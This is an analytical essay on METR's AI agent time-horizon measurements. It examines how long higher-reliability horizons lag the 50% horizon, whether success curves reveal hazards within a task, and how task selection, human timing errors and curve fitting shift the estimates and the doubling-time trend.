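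The wait in months depends on how fast horizons double. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every seven months up to early 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

| Curve and threshold | Doublings behind the 50% horizon | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Wait if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, 80% | 1.6 | 11 months | 6 months |
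| Constant hazard, 99% | 6.1 | 43 months | 22 months |
| Weibull (shape 0.7), 80% | 2.3 | 16 months | 8 months |
| Weibull (shape 0.7), 99% | 8.7 | 61 months | 31 months |
| Log-logistic (slope 0.8), 80% | 2.5 | 18 months | 9 months |
| Log-logistic (slope 0.8), 99% | 8.3 | 58 months | 30 months |

In 2025, Ord rounded the constant-hazard figures to about a year for 80% reliability, four years for 99%, and two more years for each additional nine. At the newer pace, each additional nine would take about one year with a constant hazard and about 17 months on the Weibull curve.

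Large disagreements about reliability seem smaller when converted into months of progress. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or about a year's progress at 3.6 months per doubling. The post estimates that the correction would move forecasts by no more than about a year.

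I doubt the correction is that large for an average over METR's tasks. METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so the variation among them already affects the result. When METR smoothed Claude Opus 4.6's success rates without assuming a particular curve, the 80% horizon was still a little over an hour.

All the waits in the table assume that the success curve keeps its shape as it stretches to longer tasks. If horizons have grown by the same factor at every threshold, the curve has kept its shape. The hazard has fallen by that same factor only if it is constant throughout a task, although Ord argued that this holds for any shape of curve. On a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.7, cutting the hazard by 38% at every point is enough to double all the horizons, because the stretched curve also reaches further into the region where the hazard is low. On a log-logistic curve,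 the same cut at every point would lengthen the 50% horizon by more than the 80% horizon.

The nearly equal doubling times in the 2025 paper support this assumption, though each estimate had a margin of error of about 40 days. Models released since then fit it less well. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew from 59 minutes to 12 hours, or 3.6 doublings, while the 80% horizon grew from 15 to about 70 minutes, or 2.2 doublings. If that continued, horizons at higher reliability would fall further behind the 50% horizon, and all the waits in the table would be too short.

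Part of this divergence probably comes from the way METR fits its curves. The two models ran on different versions of the task suite, and a few failures on easy tasks can flatten a model's curve a lot. METR also tried giving all models one shared slope, which predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did. With the shared slope, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about five times its 80% horizon instead of ten, close to the ratio for the 2025 models. So I think a roughly fixed curve shape is a reasonable guess between 50% and 80%, but one that nobody has tested at 99%.

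Ord's rule that the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did has had one rough test so far. The best 50% horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour in February 2026. The rule worked because two errors cancelled out. The gap between the two horizons was about twice as many doublings as Ord had assumed, but horizons were also doubling more than twice as fast, every 89 days since 2024 according to the TH1.1 release by METR (2026).

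Estimates for 99% reliability depend heavily on the assumed curve. To do ten-hour tasks at that reliability, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 690 hours if its hazard is constant, 3,100 hours on the log-logistic curve, or 4,200 hours on the Weibull curve. The last figure is about two years of full-time work for one person.

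## Does a falling success curve show how failure happens within a task?

Hamilton (2026) took the low shape parameters in his Weibull fits as evidence that models don't accumulate errors as they work, and wrote that "in fact they get better over time". Ord agreed, although he had earlier interpreted a constant hazard as a sign that agents recover badly from mistakes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*.

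A success curve compares the final scores of separate tasks and contains no observations made during a run. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fits horizons to mathematical programming puzzles, describes METR's logistic curve as a convenient form, not an account of how a model's reasoning gets worse.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a half-life of 16 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard tasks. The hazard within each task is constant.

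| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | A single half-life of 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 79% |
| 3 hours | 88% | 13% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 hours | 77% | 2% | 39% | 25% |
| 12 hours | 59% | 0.02% | 30% | 6% |

The agent's 50% horizon over all tasks is about three hours. At six hours it succeeds 39% of the time, much more than the 25% expected from a half-life of three hours. From the "all tasks" column alone, a researcher would calculate a hazard that falls from 0.6% per human minute at the start to 0.09% after six hours. A Weibull curve through the success rates at one and six hours would have a shape of 0.6, the value Ord gave for real agents.

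Yet the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works. The apparent hazard falls because hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the successes, from a third at one hour to 2% at six hours.

Statisticians have long known about this effect. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits Proschan (1963) with first showing that a mixture of populations with constant hazards has a falling hazard. Ord also mentioned the effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper, warning that every task could have a constant hazard without this being visible in the aggregate. Hamilton wrote that a task's difficulty can't be separated from its length in METR's data, and used the phrase "task time/difficulty" for this reason. The stronger claim spread despite both caveats.

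### Which hazards fit a given curve?

Zhao worked out what a success curve does say about hazards within tasks. In Zhao's model, an agent completes a task with human time t with probability

p = e^(−Z(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, Z is how hard the particular task is for this agent, and k sets the shape of the hazard within a task, which falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. Z varies from task to task, and its distribution is assumed to be the same at every task length.

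Differences in Z can make the overall curve flatter but never steeper, so a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 only shows that k is at least 0.6. The hazard within tasks could be falling, with modest differences between tasks, or it could be constant or rising, with larger differences. These combinations can produce exactly the same curve, so more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards but different difficulties, the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53.

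For METR's log-logistic curve, the slope β plays the same role as the Weibull shape, and k must be at least β. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is at most 1, and constant hazards that differ between tasks could have produced the curve. With a longer 80% horizon, β is above 1, and in Zhao's model the hazard within tasks must rise.

METR's published figures give a ratio of 0.18 for GPT-5 and about 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.6, so both are compatible with constant hazards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio is 0.254, which is too close to 0.25 to be informative. The check also works only if the curve is log-logistic. A single constant hazard would fail the check, because its ratio is 0.32.

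The estimated slope also varies between fits. METR's figures for GPT-5 on TH1 imply a slope of 0.82, but Zhao's fit to the TH1 runs gives 1.11, and the fit to TH1.1 gives 0.79. Part of the difference on TH1 may come from METR's accidental penalty on steep slopes. A slope of 1.11 would imply a rising hazard, while the other two would leave the question open.

### What repeated runs add

To learn more about how failure happens within a task, researchers need to know how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for an agent. METR's repeated runs provide this information, because an agent's runs on the same task have the same outcome more often when difficulty varies more between tasks.

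Nguyen and Fithian counted how often an agent's runs on the same task either all succeeded or all failed. If runs were independent and the agent's chance of success on each task were exactly what the fitted curve gives for that length, this should have happened in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs, including the many on tasks that were very short or very long for the agent. In METR's data, it happened in 83% of them.

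Tasks of the same length must therefore differ a lot in difficulty for a given agent, unless something else made the runs agree. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) points out that repeated runs can share a prompt template or cache state, as well as the difficulty of the task. Nguyen and Fithian didn't think one difficulty score per task would explain all the agreement, so their model also allows for extra correlation between an agent's runs on the same task.

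How often repeated runs of the same task agree varies between benchmarks and models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), models attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of runs and had an estimated 47% chance of completing a random task 20 times in a row. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, that chance would have been about 1 in 50,000. Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once but had only an 18% chance of 20 successes in a row, so its results on most tasks were mixed. GPT-5.2 had the same result in all 20 runs on 24% of tasks. For every model it covers, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* also finds a substantial gap between what the model can do at least once and what it does every time.

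Zhao uses the agreement between runs to estimate k. If the hazard is constant, an agent's chance of completing a one-hour task twice in a row is the same as its chance of completing a two-hour task of the same difficulty once. This is true of both easy and hard tasks, so it is also true of any mixture of them. The 50% horizon for two successes in a row must then be exactly half the ordinary one. In the earlier example, it would be an hour and a half.

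If the hazard rises during a task, a two-hour task is harder than two separate one-hour tasks, so the horizon for two successes in a row is more than half the ordinary horizon. If the hazard falls, the horizon for two successes is less than half the ordinary one. For r successes in a row, the horizon is the ordinary horizon divided by r^(1/k).

Here are three agents with the same log-logistic success curve, a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 0.8:

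| Hazard within each task | Chance of two successes on a ten-hour task | 50% horizon for two in a row | 50% horizon for four in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.8) | 33% | 4.2 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Constant (k = 1) | 36% | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Rises (k = 2) | 43% | 7.1 hours | 5 hours |

The agent with the rising hazard is the most consistent. The three agents share the same overall curve, so a steeper hazard within tasks must come with larger differences between tasks, which make the result depend more on the task and less on luck.

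*The Reliability Gap* (Merlet Echavarría, 2026), which Zhao cites, measured four-run horizons in METR's data. Requiring four successes in a row made the 50% horizon 2.33 times shorter on TH1 and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1, averaged over models. At those ratios, an agent with a ten-hour horizon would have a four-run horizon of just over four hours. With constant hazards, it would be 2.5 hours. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, it would be about 1.2 hours on a curve with a slope of 0.8.

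Merlet Echavarría treats the factor of 2.3 to 2.4 as a gap in reliability and doesn't draw conclusions about what happens during a task. In Zhao's model, this factor corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which would mean a rising hazard. The factor is fairly good news for someone who needs the same task done correctly repeatedly. It is much smaller than the tenfold gap between Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons, because an agent that completes a task once will often complete it again.

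### The prefix assumption

Comparing two one-hour tasks with one two-hour task provides evidence about hazards within a task only under the prefix assumption, which is that the two-hour task starts with an hour of work as hard as a one-hour task. This assumption could easily be false, because a two-hour task may have more files to read or a more complicated goal, making an agent more likely to go wrong in the first ten minutes.

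Final success rates can't show whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a long task. Suppose an agent completes 80% of 24-step tasks and 40% of 48-step tasks. On the long tasks, 80% of runs may also get through the first 24 steps, with half of those then failing. The second half is then much riskier than the first. But the long tasks may instead be harder from the start, so that only 50% of runs get through the first 24 steps and a fifth of those fail later. In that case, the first half is riskier. The final success rate is 40% either way.

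Zhao proves that this problem is general. As long as an agent's success rate on each task would fall if the task were made longer, a single survival curve can always fit the final scores, as if short tasks were the beginnings of long ones. Scores from repeated runs would normally fit this assumption even if it were false, and they contradict it only in special cases. For example, an agent might always complete half of the 24-step tasks and never complete the other half, but complete every 48-step task half of the time. The 48-step tasks can't all be extensions of the 24-step ones, because an agent that always fails a task by step 24 can't complete a 48-step version of it.

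Researchers can solve this problem with a checkpoint that records whether each run is still correct after step 24, which lets them compare the short and long versions directly. Both versions must have the same first 24 steps, and METR's tasks weren't designed that way.

### Zhao's experiments

Zhao built a task in several lengths. The model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list, then adds the next entry in the other. Starting from 3, with 2 and 1 as the first entries, the next number is 7. Every intermediate value is a single digit, and the 24-step version of a task is the first half of its 48-step version.

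Three of the experiments used Qwen3-8B and the fourth used gpt-oss-20b, both open models that reason before answering. Each experiment had 100 new tasks, with eight runs per task at each length. Zhao fixed the main analyses in advance but didn't deposit the plans with an outside registry.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Fall in accuracy on the shared steps in the longer version (95% interval) |
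|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Breakdown of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

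The two replication rows come from the same experiment. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 runs when it continued to step 48. The model did worse with the longer version on 65 of the 100 tasks and better on 17.

With the recommended settings, Qwen3-8B did about equally well on the first six steps of both versions. On steps 19 to 24, however, 13.4% of the runs that had been correct so far failed in the long version, compared with 1.8% in the short version. The steps were the same in both versions, so the length of the whole task affected how hard they were.

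Longer tasks also had longer lists in their prompts. To separate the effect of list length from that of the number of steps requested, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only the first 24 values. The longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, though they added just 144 tokens to the prompt, a tiny amount for a current model. Asking for 48 values instead of 24 lowered accuracy by another 1.3 points, which could be chance. A sentence added to the prompts that asked for only 24 values offset some of the loss.

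It isn't clear why such a small addition mattered so much. The model may have picked the right entry less reliably from a longer list, or it may have made more mistakes because its reasoning got about 40% longer. Most of the first errors seemed to come from using an entry one or two places away from the right one, but this was true for short lists too.

For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 16.9 points, and asking for more steps lowered it by 11.4. Some of this drop came from the 69 of 800 runs on the 96-step tasks that gave no readable answer. Even if all 69 had been right on the first 48 steps, accuracy on those steps would have been at least 22.8 points lower in the longer version.

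The experiments also measured how the risk of failure changed within a run, which doesn't require the prefix assumption. If that risk doesn't rise, a model that gets through the first 24 steps of a task 70% of the time should get through all 48 at least 49% of the time, since 0.7² is 0.49. In the pilot, the success rate on 48 steps was 49.5 percentage points below the minimum calculated this way, averaged over tasks. For gpt-oss-20b at 96 steps, it was 13.2 points below. So for at least some tasks, the risk was higher in the second half than in the first.

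Final scores exaggerated this rise. In the replication with the recommended settings, estimating k from final scores at different lengths gave about 7.5, while applying the same method to checkpoints within runs gave about 4.2. Zhao doesn't trust the size of this gap, because the method is unreliable with so few lengths, but final scores gave the higher estimate in all five comparisons on Qwen3-8B.

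The experiments show that the assumption can fail badly even when the longer task contains an exact copy of the shorter one. METR's long and short tasks are different projects, so there is even less reason to expect their first hours to be equally hard. But the experiments cover two fairly small models on one kind of arithmetic, without tools, so they can't show how often the assumption fails in METR's software tasks.

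### METR's runs again

Zhao then applied the repeated-run method to METR's public data from TH1 and TH1.1. Here are some results for the leading models, with the two-run horizon given as a percentage of the ordinary 50% horizon. A constant hazard would give 50%, and a falling hazard would give less.

| Model and suite | 50% horizon in Zhao's fit | Two-run horizon as a share of it (95% interval) |
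|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, TH1 | 121 minutes | 83% (72% to 92%) |
| GPT-5, TH1.1 | 241 minutes | 73% (59% to 83%) |
| Claude Opus 4, TH1.1 | 100 minutes | 60% (48% to 70%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | 664 minutes | 69% (53% to 82%) |
| GPT-5.2, TH1.1 | 1,029 minutes | 73% (50% to 87%) |

In the main analysis, the interval was entirely above 50% for all five leading models on TH1 and for nine of ten on TH1.1. Zhao also tried many variations, such as leaving out very short tasks or weighting tasks differently. Across 626 combinations of model and variation, no interval was entirely on the side of a falling hazard. These combinations reuse the same runs, so they provide much less evidence than 626 independent tests would.

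Besides the prefix assumption, the result requires that the mix of easy and hard tasks be the same at every length, that the success curve be log-logistic, and that the number of usable runs not depend on difficulty in a way that changes with length. Runs on the same task must also be independent. If a server problem made several runs fail together, their outcomes would agree more often, and the hazard would seem to rise.

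Zhao checked this by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. Pairs from the same batch didn't agree noticeably more often, though the test would probably have missed a small effect. When Zhao used only pairs from different batches, all five leading models on TH1 still had intervals above 50%. On TH1.1, only five leading models had enough of these pairs, and three of the five had intervals above 50%.

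The source of the human times mattered more. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed while METR timed them, three of the five leading models on TH1 still had intervals above 50%, but none of the ten on TH1.1 did. Nearly all of METR's longest tasks have estimated times, so excluding those tasks removes much of the information about strong models. The TH1.1 result could also partly reflect how METR's staff estimated those times.

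*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous 2026 paper that Zhao cites, independently reached a similar conclusion. It used repeated runs to correct for differences between tasks and found Weibull shape parameters above 1.

Without the prefix assumption, a k above 1 may instead mean that, across tasks, difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time, so that an eight-hour task is more than eight times as hard as a one-hour task from the first minute. METR's data can't distinguish this from a hazard that rises during each task. Neither explanation supports the claim that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task.

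### Recovery and restarts

The success curve is also weak evidence of whether agents recover from mistakes. An agent that makes many mistakes and fixes most of them can have the same curve as one that makes few and fixes none. Telling them apart requires examining the steps within each run, or inserting errors and checking whether the agent fixes them.

The agreement between METR's runs makes it less plausible that most failures are random slips. If they were, more of the failed tasks should have had some successful runs. Many failures seem to come from tasks that are beyond the agent's ability, and an agent that became better at fixing slips might still fail them.

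The same problem affects the comparison with people. In an update to his post, Hamilton suggested that the lower shape of the human curve, 0.37, means people are better at correcting errors. But the human data mix people of different skill with tasks of different difficulty, which would lower the shape even if nobody's hazard fell during a task. Repeated runs can't separate these explanations for people, because someone who has done a task once will remember it the second time.

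A long run without failure can still be a good sign. In the example with easy and hard tasks, an agent that starts on a random task has a 27% chance of failing within the first hour. If it is still on course after six hours, the task is almost certainly easy, and the agent's chance of failing in the next hour is about 5%. A supervisor would be right to worry less, although the agent hasn't become more reliable. In practice, the supervisor would need some way to tell that the run was still on course.

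Whether the hazard actually changes during a task affects whether splitting the task helps. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour task, and a user instead gives each half to a fresh copy of the agent, with a perfect handover. If the hazard falls within the task with a shape of 0.6, splitting lowers the chance of success to 40%, because the second copy has to go through the risky early period again. If the hazard is constant, the chance stays at 50%. If the hazard rises with a shape of 2, splitting raises the chance to 71%.

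Zhao tested something close to this with Qwen3-8B by giving it steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. The failure rate fell to between 1.4% and 4.6% for each block of six steps, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. The fresh start also removed the model's earlier reasoning and halved the lists, so the experiment can't show which change helped. In a real project, a user would have to check whether the work was correct at the halfway point before handing it over.

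## How far does the number depend on the tasks, the human timings and the fitted curve?

METR's published 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, but defensible analyses of the same runs give about 5 to 12 hours. Analysts can disagree about which tasks to include, how long each one takes a person, and which curve to fit. Alexander Barry examined these choices for METR in March 2026. Most of the alternatives shortened the 50% horizons of recent models, and many lengthened their 80% horizons.

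### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

Strong models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and METR's curve handles these failures badly. Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, then fitted the curve again. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

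This happens because one slope has to fit both ends of the curve. The curve for the altered results is steep and predicts fewer than one failure in 300 one-minute tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 actually fails more often than that, and the fitting method heavily penalises a curve for failures to which it assigned almost no probability. The curve fitted to the real results is therefore flatter and predicts about one failure in 50.

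The flatter curve gives lower success rates than the steeper one for short tasks but higher rates for long ones. The two curves cross between five and six hours, at a success rate of around 60%. Beyond that point the flatter curve falls more slowly, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at those lengths. Other models' 50% horizons barely changed in this test, probably because they lay further inside the range of task lengths.

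Dropping all the SWAA tasks, which take people a few seconds, changed horizons by less than 10%. The failures that affect the horizon are therefore probably on tasks that take a few minutes.

METR's regularisation mistake flattened the curves in a similar way. Regularisation penalises extreme parameter values so a curve doesn't follow random noise too closely. METR's code penalised the square of each model's slope, which pulled every curve towards a flat line on which task length makes no difference. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models, shortened those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026 by making the penalty too small to matter.

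Barry also tried about ten other ways to fit the results. One used the same slope for every model. Another capped the success rate at 99.5%, so that occasional failures on trivial tasks wouldn't distort the curve. Others used a Weibull curve, a curve with much thicker tails, or a different measure of error. Some, such as a rolling average of success rates, assumed no formula. Among the reasonable methods, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most other models varied less.

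Barry tested how well each method predicts by removing one model's results on one family of tasks, fitting the curve without them, and predicting the missing results. He repeated this for every model and family, and a single slope shared by all models had the lowest error. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. With the shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is a bit over eight hours. But the Weibull curve and METR's own curve predicted nearly as well, so this test doesn't rule out a horizon of 12 hours.

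Thomas Kwa had already acknowledged part of the problem in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so it can't match high and low success rates separately. If a model improves on long tasks it usually fails, the curve can flatten and lower the model's 80% horizon, even though the model hasn't got worse at anything. Kwa thought a more flexible decreasing curve would be better. METR hadn't used one partly because the 80% horizon began as an afterthought, and partly because it wanted a method people could easily understand.

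### What a few long tasks can do

Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. METR's confidence intervals already reflect the uncertainty from task choice, and they often range from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, including all five from RE-Bench, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Removing these tasks raises or lowers most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

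Nearly all of this drop comes from RE-Bench. On four of its five problems, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. METR counts each of these problems as eight hours long, and the suite has few other tasks of that length. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Claude Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation tasks, so the scores are probably genuine, but strength in this one kind of work added almost five hours to its horizon.

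*How to game the METR plot* made a similar complaint in December 2025, when the best models had horizons of a few hours. TH1 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning. The post argued that these were too few to support large conclusions about which developer is ahead or when general AI will arrive. With 14 independent tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. A developer could also raise its model's horizon by training it for cybersecurity and machine learning, without making it much better at other work.

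Commenters accepted that individual estimates were noisy, and one pointed out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Another replied that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still show exponential growth in horizons. Both sides seem right, since fourteen tasks are too few to rank two models with similar horizons, but the long-run trend is based on many models, and most of the growth was measured on tasks outside that range.

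METR has reduced the problem by adding tasks. It reports that the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. But the new suite soon became too easy for stronger models too. METR added its warning about values above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the point where its curve falls to 50% depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve.

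Cotra doesn't take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally either, but she points to results that don't depend on the fitted curve. By her count, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once and four reliably. That is decent evidence that it could do some day-long tasks, although most of those task lengths were estimates.

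All these figures come from TH1 and TH1.1. They may not carry over to TH2, the newer suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026.

### Errors in the human times

Barry assessed the accuracy of METR's human times by comparing different people's times on the same task. About 80% of successful attempts were within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length. Averaging four successful attempts would reduce that factor to about 1.6. But most of the longest tasks have only a researcher's estimate, which is less accurate than a single timed attempt.

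Random errors in the human times make the best models' 50% horizons too long, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. For example, a task listed at 24 hours is more likely to be a 15-hour task that someone overestimated than a 40-hour task that someone underestimated, because the suite contains more tasks of around 15 hours than of around 40. Success on that 15-hour task then counts as success on a 24-hour one.

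Errors in the human timings also shorten 80% horizons. If a task is listed at one hour but really takes five, a model that fails it appears to have failed an easy task, which flattens the model's fitted curve.

As a simple check, Barry counted every task over eight hours as taking exactly eight. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. So a few tasks with greatly overestimated times can't be the main reason for the long horizons.

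Barry's other check simulated the errors. He added more random noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizons with no noise at all. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, with the first column worked out from the published percentage changes:

| Curve | Before correction | After correction | After correction, private tasks only |
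|---|---|---|---|
| METR's curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| METR's curve with success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| METR's curve with one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |

The choice of curve changes the horizon by a factor of 1.4 before the correction and by a factor of less than 1.2 after it. Some of the disagreement between curves therefore seems to come from differences in how errors in the human times affect them. The shared slope hardly needs correcting, which is another reason to prefer it.

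However, the correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled. He couldn't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%. He expects 80% horizons to rise by perhaps 20%, with similar uncertainty.

Barry notes that reasonable choices generally leave horizons inside METR's published intervals. But correcting the human times and leaving out the public tasks, both reasonable choices, together lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours. That interval is already very wide, and it still doesn't account for errors in the human times.

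In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in each task's human time, including the times for tasks that nobody had completed. This made the horizons' intervals 14% wider. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. This could happen if the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow, and timing more people from the same pool wouldn't reveal it.

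Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47% in that reanalysis, the opposite direction from Barry's correction. Multiplying the two corrections and applying them to METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 would give a horizon of roughly 10 to 11 hours. This is a crude estimate, since the analyses weren't designed to be combined, but it shows why the evidence on human timing doesn't simply imply that METR's horizons are too long.

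### Is every tenfold increase the same size?

METR's plot has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two rises are equally large improvements. They applied item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students at the same time, to 26 AI models and METR's 228 tasks.

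METR fits its curve on the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to be curved, with the same shape for every model. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises almost linearly with the logarithm outside that range. A model that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do 30-minute ones, but a much larger one to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may be partly because much of the time people take on short tasks goes to reading instructions and submitting answers.

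Both versions of Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted results on new task families better on average than METR's shared-slope curve, on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same, so the correction matters more for the horizons of earlier models than for those of the best models of 2026.

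Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that isn't converted to human time. When suitably rescaled, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the method's own horizons do. METR's plot may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks, even where its conversion into minutes is poor.

The conversion could also fail for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. If difficulty were flat between, say, one week and one month, a small improvement in a model could multiply its horizon by four. The horizon could also seem to stop growing while models kept improving, if difficulty rose steeply over that range.

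### How long is the 80% horizon?

Jonas Moss used the same family of methods in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* and proposed cutting METR's 80% horizons by a factor of about ten. The argument depends on distinguishing a typical task of a given length from a random task of that length.

Suppose there are three equally common kinds of one-hour task, and an agent succeeds 97% of the time on easy ones, 80% on typical ones and 35% on hard ones. Its 80% horizon for typical tasks is one hour. But its success rate on a random one-hour task is only 71%, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. Its 80% horizon for random tasks is therefore shorter than an hour. At a 50% threshold, the hard tasks lower the average as much as the easy ones raise it, so the two horizons are the same.

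Moss's estimates of the two horizons are very far apart:

| 80% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 15 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Moss, typical task | 21 minutes | about 110 minutes |
| Moss, random task | 0.8 minutes | about 5 minutes |

Moss first assumed that METR's figures were for typical tasks. A METR researcher replied that they were closer to the random-task version, because METR's curve already reflects both easy and hard tasks. Moss accepted that the assumption was wrong, but still doubted that METR's method was equivalent to averaging over tasks of different difficulty.

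A statistician who works with METR built a similar model that averaged over difficulty. For recent leading models, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were many times shorter. The statistician thought the difference came from tasks whose human times were only estimates. Moss's method treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which makes the tasks seem more varied than they are. The statistician's 80% horizons described only tasks that people had completed while METR timed them.

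This explanation is plausible, and Moss's lowest figures are hard to believe. An 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes would mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a fifth of tasks that take people 48 seconds. Still, doubling METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would give 84 minutes, about 17 times Moss's estimate. Two careful analyses of largely the same data can therefore differ much more on the 80% horizon than on the 50% horizon.

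### Which errors could change the trend?

An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor doesn't change how fast horizons double. If the true values were all half of METR's, models would reach a given horizon one doubling time later, but the doubling time would be the same. This is why doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, even though the horizons changed a lot.

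Even a large error in one model's horizon has a limited effect on the doubling time estimated over a long period. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on TH1.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. These two models alone give a doubling time of 4.6 months. It would be 5.4 months if Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon were at the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, and 3.5 months if it were at the top, 66 hours. A 12-fold range in the horizon therefore changes the doubling time by a factor of less than 1.6.

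The fitted success curves don't assume exponential growth either. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizon estimates don't use the models' release dates, so the exponential pattern comes from the results.

An error changes the trend only if it affects strong and weak models differently. The regularisation mistake lengthened strong models' horizons and shortened weak models' horizons, which made growth look slightly too fast. Errors in the human times probably exaggerate recent growth too, since Barry found that they had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. His 36% correction for Claude Opus 4.6 equals about two months of progress at the rate METR measured for the period since 2024.

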